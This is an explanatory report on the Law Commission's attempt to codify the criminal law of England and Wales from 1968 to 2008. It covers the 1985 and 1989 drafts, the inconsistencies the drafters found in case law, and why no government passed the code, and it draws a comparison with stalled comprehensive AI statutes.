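# The abandoned criminal code of England and Wales (1968–2008) and the stalling of comprehensive AI statutes

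## What was the criminal code project, and why compare it with AI statutes?

England and Wales, which share one legal system, have no criminal code. To find out what counts as a crime there, a person has to read many Acts of Parliament and also judges' decisions, because the Acts leave some offences and many defences undefined. From 1968 the Law Commission, their official law-reform body, worked on a plan to put the criminal law into one statute. It published a draft in April 1989, but the draft never became law, and the Commission dropped the plan from its programme in 2008.

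Several governments have since tried to write a single general law on artificial intelligence. The European Union has passed one, while others have run into long delays. Any such law has to fit with existing rules on consumer protection, product safety and liability, much as a criminal code has to fit with existing case law and statutes. This similarity does not obviously explain the delays, and judging whether it does requires knowing what the Law Commission attempted.

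### Common law, statutes and codes

Theft shows how the main terms differ. The basic offence used to be called larceny, and judges had defined it, roughly, as taking and carrying away another person's property. Law that judges make by deciding cases is called common law. Parliament then added statutes, such as one of 1565 that made pickpocketing a capital crime. These statutes relied on the judges' definition.

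In 1827 Parliament replaced ninety-two statutes with a single Larceny Act. This was a consolidation, meaning that it re-enacted existing statutes in one place without substantial change. P. R. Glazebrook points out in *Criminal Law Reform*, an encyclopedia history of the subject, that the new Act still did not define larceny. Parliament supplied a definition only in 1916.

A restatement covers more than a consolidation because it also sets out the judge-made rules, without altering them. It can be a textbook or an Act. Codification puts the whole of the law on a subject into a code, which is one statute or a small set of them, so that later changes are made by amending that text. Making a code usually requires changing some of the law. The Theft Act 1968 came close to codifying one part of the criminal law. It merged larceny and other offences of dishonest taking into a single offence of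 theft, and it set out most of the rules on that offence.

Codifiers face a difficult choice about how much of the law to change. In *Constructing A Criminal Code*, which draws on work on a draft code for Scotland, Pamela Ferguson lists this among the first things they should settle. They must decide whether to restate the current law whatever its merits or try to improve it, and if they try to improve it, how much reform they can attempt without putting the code at risk.

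### The Law Commission's duty to codify

Victorian reformers had tried more than once to get a criminal code, but a permanent body with the job of pursuing one was new in the 1960s. Gerald Gardiner, a barrister who became Lord Chancellor in the Labour government of 1964, thought the law was in too poor a state to leave to temporary committees. According to the Law Commission's *Inside Modern Law Reform* (2023), Gardiner told the House of Lords that things do not get done "unless it is somebody's job to do them", and that nobody in England had ever had the job of keeping the law in good order.

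The Law Commissions Act 1965 required the new Commission to keep the law under review with a view to reforming it systematically, "including in particular the codification of such law". The same sentence covers removing anomalies, repealing obsolete statutes and reducing the number of separate Acts. The barrister Paul Jarvis, writing for the Commission's fiftieth anniversary in 2015, interprets this wording as making codification a particular duty.

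The Commission has five commissioners, all lawyers, with a judge as chair. Every few years it sends the Lord Chancellor a programme of subjects to examine. It usually publishes a consultation paper on each subject and then a report, often with a draft bill attached. A draft bill becomes law only if Parliament passes it, which in practice means that a government has to find time for it. Jarvis gives an estimate that about 70 per cent of the Commission's recommendations become law.

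Gardiner was more cautious about codification than the Act might suggest. The Law Commission's *Tenth Programme of Law Reform* (2008) reproduces a passage from *Law Reform Now*, a book he edited before taking office. He saw an "extremely strong case" for codifying English law bit by bit but did not want to give the work high priority. He thought reform had to come first, because a code of the existing law would contain great masses of obsolete or unjust rules, which Parliament would then have to remove.

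### The slow start, 1968 to 1980

Ministers were less patient about the criminal law, and in 1967 the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, declared that the time had come for a complete criminal code. In response, the Commission included in its Second Programme a comprehensive examination of the criminal law "with a view to its codification". Glazebrook dates this to 1967, but Jarvis and most other accounts use 1968. Jenkins's successor, James Callaghan, welcomed the proposals for the government in February 1968, according to the *Criminal Law Codification* entry in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

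Two bodies shared the work from the beginning. The Criminal Law Revision Committee, a standing committee of judges, practitioners and a few academics, had advised the Home Secretary on specific points since 1959. A month after Callaghan's answer, the minister Dick Taverne told the Commons that the committee was reviewing criminal evidence and the lesser common law offences, and would later take on sexual offences and offences against the person, including homicide (Hansard, 1968). The Law Commission had begun on the general principles of liability with the help of a working party. The Law Commission had a duty to codify, but some of the most important crimes were left to a committee that, in Glazebrook's judgement, had no interest in codification.

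The working party ran until 1973. Its leading figure was Glanville Williams, the foremost academic writer on English criminal law. It published papers on the mental element in crime (what a defendant must have intended or known), the liability of accomplices, defences, and "inchoate" offences such as attempt and conspiracy, which a person can commit even if the intended crime never happens. Its members took much from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute had drafted between 1952 and 1962 as a pattern for American states. Like the Americans, they asked what the best rule on each point would be, rather than only restating the existing one. Glazebrook considers that this proved too ambitious, and the Commission discontinued the work.

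Reports on single topics followed. Glazebrook names eight between 1970 and 1980, on subjects from criminal damage to the territorial reach of the law, and finds them poorly coordinated with one another and with the committee's work. Parliament acted on the four that covered criminal damage, conspiracy, attempt and forgery. Some of the material was centuries old. The Law Commission's working paper on treason and sedition, *Codification of the Criminal Law* (1977), begins its account of the present law of treason with the Treason Act 1351 and the offence of "compassing the King's death".

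By the late 1970s the Commission had concluded that it lacked the resources for the whole task. It was responsible for the entire law, and only a small part of its staff worked on crime. Jarvis writes that it very reluctantly set codification aside to concentrate on other areas.

### Smith's team and the draft of 1985

A proposal from the Society of Public Teachers of Law, the association of university law teachers, revived the project. In 1980 the society's sub-committee on criminal law suggested that a group of members take up the question and report to the Commission. The Commission agreed, and in 1981 it appointed a team of four academics under J. C. Smith of the University of Nottingham. Smith was co-author of the leading textbook on English criminal law and had been the society's president in 1979–80.

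The team had to propose a code's aims, contents and structure, and to draft the general principles of liability, a standard terminology and rules for how courts should interpret the code. The team delivered its report in November 1984, and the Commission published it in 1985 as Law Com No 143. The attached draft bill covered the general principles and included offences against the person as a sample of how the code would set out specific crimes.

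Smith (1986), in *Codification of the Criminal Law*, a published lecture with the same title as the report, explained how the team chose its rules. Where the courts had settled a rule, the team generally restated it, whether or not its members liked it. Where an official body such as the Law Commission or the Criminal Law Revision Committee had found the law defective, the team followed that body's proposal as closely as it could. Some areas fit neither case. Ashworth (2005), in *John Cyril Smith*, a memoir for the British Academy, adds that where the team found the common law too contradictory to restate, it made its own recommendations. Smith acknowledged that the draft was more than a restatement, but insisted that the policy views of three or four academics should carry little weight. If Parliament preferred another rule on some point, it could substitute that rule without weakening the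 case for a code.

The drafting was also unusual in that parliamentary counsel, the specialist lawyers who write government bills, took no part. The team aimed for what its report called a "simple relatively spare style", with sentences that were easy to read even when they had to be long. Smith admitted having doubted whether academics with no training in drafting could manage it, and attributed any success to time and to how severely the members criticised one another's work.

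The team also tried to control how courts would interpret the code. Smith at first thought it impracticable to write rules of interpretation but came to regard them as vital. Under clause 3, courts would have to give effect to plain words. The bill included worked illustrations to show judges what a clause was for, and if a provision was still ambiguous, they could consult the Commission's final report. Smith worried that courts would otherwise give the words a meaning they could not reasonably bear and so defeat Parliament's intention, as he believed they had done with recent Acts on forgery and conspiracy.

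The Commission invited comments from the legal professions and the public. The Home Office, which would have had to sponsor a bill, showed less interest. When an MP asked in November 1986 what consultations it had held, it answered "None" (Hansard, 1986). The detailed scrutiny came from groups of judges and practising lawyers around the country, each led by a circuit judge, a middle-ranking judge who tries serious crime. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Consultative Report on Codification of the General Part of the Criminal Law* describes substantial support for the principle of codification, both in the groups' responses and in the wider public debate.

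### The draft of 1989

The Law Commission (1989) published its own version on 18 April 1989 as *A Criminal Code for England and Wales*, Law Com No 177. One volume contained the report and a draft Criminal Code Bill, and the other contained a commentary on the clauses. The Commission recommended without hesitation that England and Wales should have a code.

The bill had two parts. Part I contained the general principles, which apply whatever the crime, and Part II the specific offences, now in a larger number than the sample of 1985. Much of what is known about the opening clauses outside specialist circles comes from Hong Kong, whose government asked its own law reform body in August 1989 whether to adopt the English draft. That body went through Part I clause by clause:

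- Clause 2 would have left offences committed before the code came into force under the old law, apart from some rules of procedure and evidence.
- Clause 3 dealt with the creation of offences, in line with the courts' own view that judges no longer had power to invent new ones.
- Clause 4 would have abolished listed common law offences and replaced them with offences in the code. Common law rules inconsistent with the code would also have gone. The remaining common law rules, and the courts' powers over them, would have survived.
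- Clause 5 provided for schedules of amendments to existing Acts and of Acts to repeal.
- Clause 7 pointed to a schedule giving, for each offence in the code, the type of trial, the punishment, any restriction on who could prosecute, and the lesser verdicts open to a jury.

The draft thus covered the main criminal law and left a good deal outside. Smith put the number of offences in English law at seven thousand or more, and the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong spoke of the advantage of having "all major offences" and the general principles in a single piece of legislation. The draft also deliberately left out some defences. A clause in the 1985 version preserved any common law justification or excuse that did not conflict with the code. Smith thought a closed list of defences impossible because many of these rules, such as the one that then allowed parents to chastise their children, also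 belong to the civil law. With a closed list, the criminal law might forbid something that the civil law allowed.

The Hong Kong commissioners recommended adopting the finished draft unless they saw good reason against a particular clause. They did not extend this to the larger reforms that the drafters had taken from official committees, such as the Butler Committee's on mentally disordered offenders, because they did not want to import changes of that size without consulting the public. Glazebrook calls the 1989 text more timid than the team's. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code*, a short later summary, coolly describes much of the draft as setting out either the law as it stood or recently proposed reforms, which were "open to criticism".

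### What a code was supposed to achieve

Supporters of the code promised that it would make the law more consistent, easier to find, easier to understand and more certain. Smith, who put consistency first, was not enthusiastic about codes in general and had not supported the Commission's earlier plan to codify contract law, which seemed to work well enough without a code. Criminal law was different, in Smith's account, because accidents of history led courts to treat similar defendants differently for no reason. One four-line clause of the code, for example, would have replaced at least two conflicting rules on people who try, conspire or encourage others to commit a crime that turns out to be impossible.

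Critics replied that anyone who wanted a clear account of the law could already read Smith's textbook. Smith answered that no book can describe a confused body of law simply. His point is fair, but it supports any method of tidying the law, not just a single statute.

The promise of certainty was more open to criticism. One critic predicted that courts would produce so many new decisions on the code's meaning that "the medicine" would soon be worse than the disease. Smith conceded that this could happen. The Theft Act 1968 contained a provision on obtaining a "pecuniary advantage" by deception that one senior judge called "a judicial nightmare". That provision had been written in haste while the bill was going through Parliament, and Smith blamed the result on bad drafting. How far a code would have settled the law depended on how well it was drafted and how judges interpreted it, and no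 one could measure either in advance.

Smith also made a constitutional argument. When judges reinterpret a common law crime, the new meaning applies to acts already done. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that knowing that death or serious injury was highly probable was not enough for murder. Smith asked how many people were serving life sentences because judges had been giving juries the wider test since 1974. A change that makes the law harsher is worse, because someone can be convicted for conduct that was not an offence at the time. A change made by Parliament normally applies only to future acts.

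The most common objection was that a code would freeze the law. Smith agreed that this had some force and gave an example. The 1985 draft restated the old rule that a conviction abroad prevents a second trial in England. Soon after the team submitted its report, the Court of Appeal made an exception for a man whom a foreign court had convicted in his absence and who was very unlikely ever to serve the sentence. The code would have made that difficult. Smith thought such losses would be few, because by the 1980s only a handful of offences still rested on common law and their recent development was nothing to be proud of.

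### Where the dates 1968 and 2008 come from

The dates in this report's title come from "RIP: The Criminal Code (1968–2008)", a 2009 editorial in the *Criminal Law Review* by Ian Dennis, a legal scholar who had published "The Case for Codification" in 1986. The first date marks the Commission's Second Programme. The second marks its Tenth, published in June 2008, in which the Commission dropped the criminal code as a project.

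"Abandoned" therefore describes the project but not quite the ambition to codify. In the same document, the Law Commission said it "continues to believe that codification is desirable", and it repeated its support in *Simplification of the Criminal Law*, the account of the work that replaced the code.

### Laws that replace and laws that add

A comprehensive AI statute is one law that sets rules for AI across many sectors and uses, whereas sectoral rules govern one industry or type of product, such as medical devices or financial services. Unlike a code in the Law Commission's sense, a comprehensive statute need not contain all the law on its subject.

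A code replaces existing rules. Clauses 4 and 5 of the 1989 draft show that the drafters had to identify each offence, rule and Act that would go, and provide a substitute for whatever people still needed. A law can instead leave existing rules in force and add to them. Suppose a company sells software that helps doctors read X-rays. It already has to follow the rules on medical devices, and it may have to pay compensation under product liability law if a defect injures a patient. A new AI statute might require the company to test the software for errors and keep records. If the statute only adds to the older rules, the company must satisfy all of them together, and someone has to work out what happens when two of them require different things or when none covers an injury. If the statute replaces the older rules for AI products, the company has one set of duties, but the drafters must first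 decide which parts of medical device and liability law to carry over.

Real laws both add rules and replace them. The draft code preserved a good deal of common law, and an AI statute may repeal some older provisions while leaving most in place. Still, the difference affects what we can learn from the criminal code. If the code failed because old rules were hard to reconcile, a law that only adds rules should pass more easily, and trouble should appear afterwards, when companies and regulators have to apply the new rules beside the old. If it failed because no government would give it parliamentary time, the choice between adding and replacing may matter much less than how badly ministers want the law.

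## Why could the drafters not simply write down the existing law?

A code that replaces the old law has to contain a rule on every point it covers. J. C. Smith's team, which wrote the 1985 draft, copied the existing rule wherever the courts had settled the matter. But on many points English law had two or three rules at once, and which one applied could depend on an accident of history. Smith worked through several examples in reply to critics of the project in his 1986 lecture, printed in the *Denning Law Journal*.

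### Crimes that could not have succeeded

Suppose Ann urges Ben to steal from a safe. Ben agrees and forces it open, but it is empty. Ann seems to be guilty of incitement, which is encouraging someone to commit a crime. Both seem to be guilty of conspiracy, which is agreeing to commit one, and Ben of attempt. English courts had long argued over whether a person could be guilty of any of these if the intended crime was impossible. When Smith was preparing his lecture, the answer depended on the charge:

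| Charge | Source of the rule | Effect of impossibility in early 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Common law | Usually a defence, under *Haughton v Smith* (1973) |
| Conspiracy at common law | Common law | The same |
| Conspiracy under statute | Criminal Law Act 1977, as amended in 1981 | Uncertain: perhaps the rule for attempts, perhaps a third rule |
| Attempt | Criminal Attempts Act 1981 | Sometimes a defence, under *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) |

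In *Haughton v Smith*, the police stopped a van carrying stolen corned beef, then let it drive on to meet Roger Smith. Because the police had recovered the goods, they no longer counted as stolen, and the House of Lords held that he could not be guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods. In 1981 Parliament passed an Act to reverse that result for attempts. The Lords then acquitted Mrs Ryan, who had admitted buying a video recorder that she believed to be stolen, because nobody could prove that it was stolen. J. C. Smith thought the Lords had frustrated Parliament's intention, partly because the Act was poorly worded. Lawyers also could not always tell whether a conspiracy case fell under the statute or the common law.

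Nobody had ever offered a reason for treating these charges differently, and Smith did not believe there was one. A faithful restatement would have needed a separate provision for each charge, including one whose content no one knew. The team wrote a single rule instead. Under clause 54(1), a person could be guilty of any of the three offences if the crime would have been possible "in the circumstances which he believes or hopes exist". Ann and Ben would both be guilty, as would someone who picked an empty pocket or brought a harmless powder into the country believing it was heroin.

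That was a policy choice, because it would have made some people guilty of a crime who were not guilty at common law. The team defended it by pointing out that Parliament had already chosen this rule for attempts after a full debate. Smith added that any alternative would be longer and harder to interpret. His point is a little uncomfortable, because it lets ease of drafting affect who is guilty of a crime.

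The law later moved towards the single rule in separate steps. In May 1986 the Lords overruled *Anderton v Ryan* in *R v Shivpuri*, where the defendant thought he was carrying drugs but had only powdered vegetable matter. The Serious Crime Act 2007 replaced common law incitement with offences of encouraging or assisting a crime. Conspiracy to defraud, which the 1977 Act had left to the common law, remained a common law offence. In Hong Kong, the Law Reform Commission considered the draft code's clause on incitement and the English Acts of 1977 and 1981 as possible models, and a bill that followed would have removed the defence of impossibility for all three offences at once.

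### Trousers, legs and an airgun

Smith's next example was a man charged with criminal damage, because a dog is property, after killing a dog that was attacking him. If he says he was defending his trousers, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 applies. If he says he was defending his leg, the common law applies, and his chances are worse. Smith did not explain why, but the reason lies in section 5 of the Act. It gives a lawful excuse to a person who honestly believes that property needs immediate protection and that the means used are reasonable, even if the belief is foolish. At common law, the jury has to ask whether the force was in fact reasonable. A man who panicked and used far more force than necessary might therefore be acquitted if he was defending his trousers but convicted if he was defending his leg.

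The same thing happened when one person injured another to rescue a stranger. Most rescuers are both protecting the stranger and preventing a crime, but the law that applied depended on which purpose the defendant described. Common law cases governed private defence, and section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 governed the prevention of crime.

A drafter could have copied out both rules about the dog. Nobody had to defend the difference while one rule was in a statute and the other in the cases, but if both had been in the same bill, a minister would have had to explain to Parliament why the law gave a wider defence to someone protecting their trousers than to someone protecting their legs. The alternative was to choose one rule for both. Applying the honest-belief test to legs would have excused more people who used excessive force, and applying the common law test to trousers would have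 convicted some people whom Parliament had decided to protect in 1971.

In a more serious example, a man picks up an airgun and, without considering whether it might be loaded, aims it at someone and fires. The pellet breaks the victim's spectacles and destroys an eye. Under the law in 1986, he would have been guilty of criminal damage to the spectacles but of no crime for destroying the eye.

The reason was that two statutes used different words for the defendant's state of mind. Criminal damage required recklessness, and in *Caldwell* (1981) the House of Lords had held that this included giving no thought to an obvious risk. The Offences against the Person Act 1861 required the defendant to act "maliciously", which the courts took to mean that he had foreseen some injury. The man with the airgun had foreseen nothing, but he would have been guilty of manslaughter if the victim had died of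 the wound within a year and a day. Smith noted that in *Caldwell* the Lords had called the distinction between foreseeing a risk and failing to think of it impracticable for juries, although juries were still using it whenever they tried someone for a malicious injury.

Any code that defined recklessness once, for all crimes, had to settle a dispute among English criminal lawyers. "Subjectivists" held that people should be criminally liable only for risks they knew they were taking, while "objectivists" thought that failing to notice an obvious risk could be just as blameworthy. Smith had his own opinion but insisted that the case for a code was equally good whichever side won. He was right logically, but a member of either camp could still dislike the definition enough to oppose the whole bill.

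In 2003 the Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G*, a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop. They took their definition of recklessness from clause 18 of the 1989 draft code, which requires that the defendant be aware of the risk. The man with the airgun would now be guilty of neither offence. The decision removed the inconsistency by reducing the law's protection of spectacles, while its protection of eyes stayed the same.

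The law on other parts of the example has changed less. Parliament abolished the year-and-a-day rule in 1996, but the Act of 1861 stayed in force. The Law Commission's *Reform of Offences against the Person* (2015) criticised the law for setting the same five-year maximum for causing "grievous bodily harm" under section 20 as for causing "actual bodily harm" under section 47. The Commission's *Implementation Table* lists that report as "Pending". As for the dog, Parliament put some of the common law of self-defence into a statute in 2008 and left the separate test for property where it was.

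### How copying a rule can change it

Writing down even a rule that every lawyer knows can change the law. Courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and critics asked why the team had left this principle out. Smith answered that judges applied it only when they wanted to. If they had always applied it, he said, the prosecution would have lost nearly every disputed case it had won, and offences that require no proof of fault would hardly exist. A clause stating the textbook principle would have bound judges to follow it every time, which would have been a very large reform. The Texas Penal Code expressly excluded the principle, as Pamela Ferguson notes in *Constructing A Criminal Code*.

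The law on helping someone else commit a crime showed a different danger. An Act of 1861 refers to people who "aid, abet, counsel or procure" an offence. Lawyers had used these words since at least the sixteenth century, and the words had acquired technical meanings, some of which depended on whether the helper was at the scene. In 1975 the Court of Appeal gave them their ordinary meaning instead. It reasoned that each probably meant something different, because Parliament would not have used four words where two or three would do. Smith thought this was quite wrong. His criticism implies that copying an old phrase may not preserve the old law.

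### Restatement or reform

Lord Justice Gibson, who had chaired the Law Commission while the team was at work, came to believe that the Commission had given the team the wrong instructions. In July 1985 he told the annual meeting of Justice, a law reform organisation, that the Commission should have asked the team simply to state the law as it was. He thought the Commission had confused codification with reform.

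Smith acknowledged the force of Gibson's argument against including major reforms, such as the Butler Committee's proposals on mentally disordered offenders. Gibson accepted that some changes were necessary for "effective and coherent codification", so the two disagreed about how much to change. Smith used his examples to argue that even the minimum change was substantial. He said a bare restatement would not have deserved to be called a code, because a code has to be consistent and the existing law was not.

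Francis Bennion, a former government drafter, had a practical reason for wanting less reform. In a passage quoted by Ferguson, he argued that a code could pass only if its promoters could stop MPs from proposing amendments of substance. Parliamentary procedure allowed that only if the bill itself made no changes of substance. Celia Wells, writing in the same journal in 1986, argued that the project was one of reform, although the team had expected a draft that largely restated the law to have a better chance in Parliament. If Wells was right, the code could not properly use the quick procedure that Bennion thought it needed.

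These arguments left the drafters with a bad choice. A bill that changed nothing might pass quickly but would preserve oddities such as the trousers and the spectacles, while a bill that removed them would need a full debate. There is some evidence for both fears. Ferguson reports that New Zealand's Crimes Bill of 1989 failed partly because it merged murder with manslaughter. She also cites an Australian commentator who blamed the failure of a code in Victoria on poor salesmanship and on a political system that rewards popular measures rather than tidying the law.

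Smith's assurance that Parliament could replace any rule it disliked without weakening the case for a code also needs some qualification. It works well for clause 54(1), which deals with a single question, but less well for a definition such as recklessness, on which many other clauses depend. Skinner (2009), in *Codification and the Common Law*, observes that clause-by-clause amendment tends to damage a code's coherence. She adds that drafters who foresee this may leave out worthwhile changes to get a bill through, which is more or less what Bennion advised.

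The argument made in 1985 had already come up during the preparation of the consolidating Acts of 1861, according to Rowbotham and Stevenson's *Societal Dystopias and Legal Utopias*. Charles Greaves, who edited a leading treatise on crime and worked on the bills, asked what anyone would gain from consolidating all the statutes without amending them, since the result would include provisions that Parliament ought to repeal. One of the seven resulting Acts was the Offences against the Person Act, and its word "maliciously" still protected the man with the airgun 125 years later.

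Another reason was Gerald Gardiner's preference for reforming the law before codifying it. The Law Commission had followed this order with contract law. Cartwright (2026) recounts in *Codification in the Common Law* that by 1972 it had preliminary drafts covering the whole of the general law of contract, but suspended the work. It explained that whether the rules needed changing was a question "logically anterior to codification", which it should deal with first. It never went back to the contract code. After 1989 it adopted a similar plan for crime, reviewing one area at a time before assembling the results.

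The plan was sensible in that it let Parliament consider one controversy at a time, but Smith's examples suggest an objection. The Acts on criminal damage, conspiracy and attempt each followed a Commission report on a single subject, and the odd results appeared where the reformed law met other areas of law. Smith believed that consistency required "an overall view of the whole system". Piecemeal reform could produce that consistency only if someone kept checking each new piece against all the others, which comes close to having a code in mind from the start.

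### Would a code have frozen the law?

Critics of the draft code also feared that judges would lose the power to correct the law. Smith conceded that clause 15(5) of the 1985 draft would have prevented the Court of Appeal from deciding as it did in *Thomas*, where a foreign court had convicted a man in his absence. The Commission could adjust the clause before the bill went to Parliament, but he admitted that no drafter could foresee every such case.

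He answered that the judges had made little good use of the power they would lose. His main example was murder. The Homicide Act 1957 described its mental element as "malice aforethought", a phrase from the thirteenth century. Since 1957 the House of Lords had decided five cases on what a murderer must intend or foresee, and Smith thought it impossible to state the result with confidence. The most recent decision, in February 1986, had rejected the guidance for juries that the Lords had given a year earlier and put nothing general in its place. (They supplied a clearer test in *R v Woollin* in 1998.) In other areas the judges had mostly widened crimes. Affray had once required an unlawful fight between at least two people in public, but by the 1980s one person could commit it in private. A court had also recently held that a single prostitute could be running a "disorderly house", even though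 the common law requires two to make a brothel.

This argument was strong for criminal law but need not hold for other branches of law. Cartwright quotes Andrew Burrows, a legal scholar who was a Law Commissioner at the time, as not wanting the non-criminal common law to be "frozen by widespread legislative intervention". Mary Arden, who chaired the Commission in the late 1990s, answered such fears by arguing that judges could treat a code as a starting point for developing the law further.

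In practice, English judges start with the words of a codifying Act and, if these are unclear, look at the cases from which the rule came. After the Sale of Goods Act 1893, which codified sales law, courts went on citing earlier decisions. This makes the law less likely to freeze, but Skinner points out that if lawyers keep returning to the old cases, the cases will soon overtake the code as the main source of law, and much of the benefit of having a code will disappear.

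The team's own protection against freezing the law was clause 49, which kept common law justifications and excuses in force beside the code and preserved the courts' power to decide whether such a rule existed and how far it went. Smith illustrated the need for this with the recent *Gillick* case, in which the House of Lords held that a doctor could lawfully give contraceptive advice to a girl under sixteen if she could understand it and consent, and the doctor believed her health required it. A man who had sex with the girl would be committing a crime, and the doctor might know that the advice made this more likely. Under the ordinary rules the doctor would be guilty of helping him. In Smith's view the Lords had created a new justification, which clause 49 would have allowed them to do under the code.

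The idea came from the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whose draft code had influenced those of Canada and New Zealand. The Canadian Criminal Code preserves common law defences but forbids courts to create offences. *Common Law Expansions of Criminal Liability*, a Canadian legal text, explains that the two provisions are consistent because a new defence cannot take a citizen by surprise in the way a new crime can. Ferguson argues that if a code omits a crime, one offender may escape before the legislature fills the gap, but if it omits a defence, a court may have to convict someone whom most people think innocent.

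Not everyone wanted the exception. The unofficial draft code for Scotland, which Ferguson helped to write, would have abolished common law defences along with the rest. The Irish Times' *Meeting the challenge of codifying the criminal law* argues that judges in Ireland had handled some defences badly, notably provocation, and that a code was a good opportunity to put them in order. Clause 49 would also have meant that ordinary readers could not find every defence in the code. The clause would not have helped in *Thomas* either, because it preserved rules that excused defendants, and the court in that case had taken a protection away from one.

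### A warning from the Theft Act

England already had an example of what could go wrong when a definition was added to a statute just for completeness. Under the Theft Act 1968, a thief must act "with the intention of permanently depriving" the owner. The Criminal Law Revision Committee, which prepared the Act, was content to leave the phrase undefined, so that courts would continue to rely on the older cases. But the government was then committed to a comprehensive code, and the Home Office wanted the bill to be "as complete a statement of the law as practicable", so it added a definition, now section 6.

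Section 6 covers people who do not mean the owner to lose a thing for good but treat it as their own to dispose of, as well as some kinds of borrowing. The academic J. R. Spencer wrote that the section "sprouts obscurities at every phrase". In 1985 the Court of Appeal applied it in *Lloyd*, where a cinema projectionist had lent films to an accomplice for a few hours so that they could make pirate copies. The court was inclined to agree with Spencer. It held that judges should read the section to cover nothing that would have fallen outside the phrase before 1968, and it quashed the convictions.

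On the court's reading, the Act's several-line definition had therefore added nothing to the law, and anyone who wanted to know what the section meant had to read the old cases as well. Smith called codification of that sort "a great nuisance" and said that if all codification had to be like it, he would oppose it as firmly as anyone. He blamed the drafting and believed that a team of specialists with several years to work could do better. He added that if the scrutiny then under way could not produce clearer law than recent criminal statutes, the Commission should give up the project.

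## Why did the draft code never become law?

No government ever introduced the draft code in Parliament, so it was never put to a vote. Members first discussed it on 22 May 1989, about five weeks after the Law Commission published it, when Lord Hailsham, a former Lord Chancellor, asked the Home Office about its plans. He told the minister, Earl Ferrers, that no individual peer could steer a bill of this size through Parliament (Hansard, 1989). He asked the government to give it some priority, even if one or two measures that were more contentious had to give way. Ferrers replied that ministers needed more than a month to decide, and that some of the proposals were controversial, though not along party lines.

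Baroness Phillips teasingly offered Ferrers the opposition's cooperation if ministers would withdraw their Water and Electricity Bills, which were to privatise those industries, and bring in the code instead. Ministers did have to choose which bills got time, and Ferrers called these two among the most important they had. Hailsham then suggested that the government could get round the controversy by introducing the draft in the Lords without committing itself to every clause, and see what came of the debate. Ferrers did not take up the idea.

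Hailsham's son, Douglas Hogg, answered for the Home Office in the Commons on 13 July. According to Hansard (1989), he saw many advantages in a code but also some objections. He thought that no one could ever codify the criminal law in its entirety, and he raised the familiar objection that a code might inhibit the courts from developing the law. The first objection had little force against this draft, which left out a great many minor offences. Neither minister rejected the draft or gave a date for a decision.

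### One area at a time

In July 1991, Lord Foot asked what progress the government was making on the code. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, replied in a written answer that the Commission was preparing a smaller bill "in furtherance of that project", covering non-fatal offences against the person and some defences and general principles (Hansard, 1991).

Accounts differ on why the Law Commission changed course. Jarvis writes that Parliament would never have had enough time for so large a bill, so the Commission hoped to get smaller ones passed and eventually combine them. In its own summary, the Commission instead found fault with the draft and concluded that each area needed modernising before it could be codified. If length was the main trouble, a short bill on a well-known problem should have had a much better chance.

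The short bill appeared on 16 November 1993, in the Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code: Offences against the Person and General Principles* (1993), Law Com No 218. Henry Brooke, the judge who then chaired the Commission, spent much of the next two years trying to interest people in it. Brooke (2016), in *Making the Criminal Law Simpler*, reproduces a talk that he gave to chief constables in October 1995, which set the existing offences beside the proposed ones. In outline, they compared as follows:

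| Existing offence | What the defendant must have intended or foreseen | Maximum sentence | Replacement in the 1993 bill | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wounding or causing grievous bodily harm with intent (section 18 of the 1861 Act) | Grievous bodily harm | Life | Intentionally causing serious injury | Life |
| Wounding or inflicting grievous bodily harm (section 20) | Some harm, however slight | 5 years | Recklessly causing serious injury | 5 years |
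| Assault occasioning actual bodily harm (section 47) | Only what common assault requires | 5 years | Intentionally or recklessly causing injury | 3 years |
| Common assault | That the victim would suffer or expect unlawful force | 6 months | Assault | 6 months |

Sections 20 and 47 of the 1861 Act do not specify what the defendant must have intended or foreseen, so police officers and juries depend on case law. The 1993 bill specified the required mental state for each offence and defined "recklessly" as being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it.

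Brooke used recent cases to show the problems the old wording caused. Santokh Singh Mandair went to prison in 1991 for throwing dilute sulphuric acid at his wife. The jury acquitted him under section 18, which uses the word "cause", but convicted him under section 20, which uses "inflict". The dispute over whether the two words matched reached the House of Lords, which decided by four to one that causing harm included inflicting it. The Court of Appeal then quashed the conviction anyway, because the trial judge had not told the jury what state of mind section 20 required.

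Robert Spratt's case was close to Smith's example of the man with the airgun. Spratt fired an airgun from the window of his flat, and the pellets hit a seven-year-old girl playing below. He pleaded guilty to assault occasioning actual bodily harm, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because, on his account, he had not realised there was any risk. Under the 1993 bill, a jury that believed him would also have had to acquit him of causing injury. Brooke answered that Parliament would then have to consider a specific offence of firing dangerous weapons in such places. Here the simpler law was also a policy choice that a minister would have had to defend after the next such shooting.

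He also counted eighteen convictions since January 1993 that the Court of Appeal had set aside because judges had misdescribed the law of self-defence. One was that of Alan Scarlett, a Leeds publican who had bundled a drunken man out of his pub. The man fell down some steps and died. Scarlett spent eighteen weeks in prison, and the trial and appeal cost £50,000. The bill would have put the rule in one subsection. The Association of Chief Police Officers, the Metropolitan Police and the Police Federation all welcomed the proposals, so police opposition was probably not why they failed.

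Members of Parliament seem to have been more worried about how they themselves would handle the bill. In a companion post, Brooke describes the evidence he gave to the Commons Home Affairs Committee on 18 May 1994. The Criminal Justice and Public Order Bill was then going through Parliament, and members had put down a record number of new clauses, many of them creating offences to deal with particular problems. John Greenway, a member of the committee, said that this made criminal law far more contentious for politicians than it looked to lawyers. Brooke answered that law reform could work only by agreement and with a new procedure to carry it through. The following month, the committee's chairman, Ivan Lawrence, told the Commons that almost everyone agreed on the value of a code but that it was "light years away" because there was no time for it in the parliamentary year. He suggested a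 select committee, perhaps drawn from both Houses, devoted solely to reforming the criminal law.

Brooke also pressed the case with the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, in 1995. In 1998 a new government consulted on its own version of the bill but did not introduce it either. The Law Commission's implementation table lists the 1993 report as "Implemented in part" through the Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004, which left the main offences of 1861 in place.

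### What happened to the other parts

The 1993 bill was the centrepiece of the new approach, but the Commission listed eleven projects under the heading of legislating the code. Its implementation table makes it possible to follow them:

| Subject | Final report | Result |
|---|---|---|
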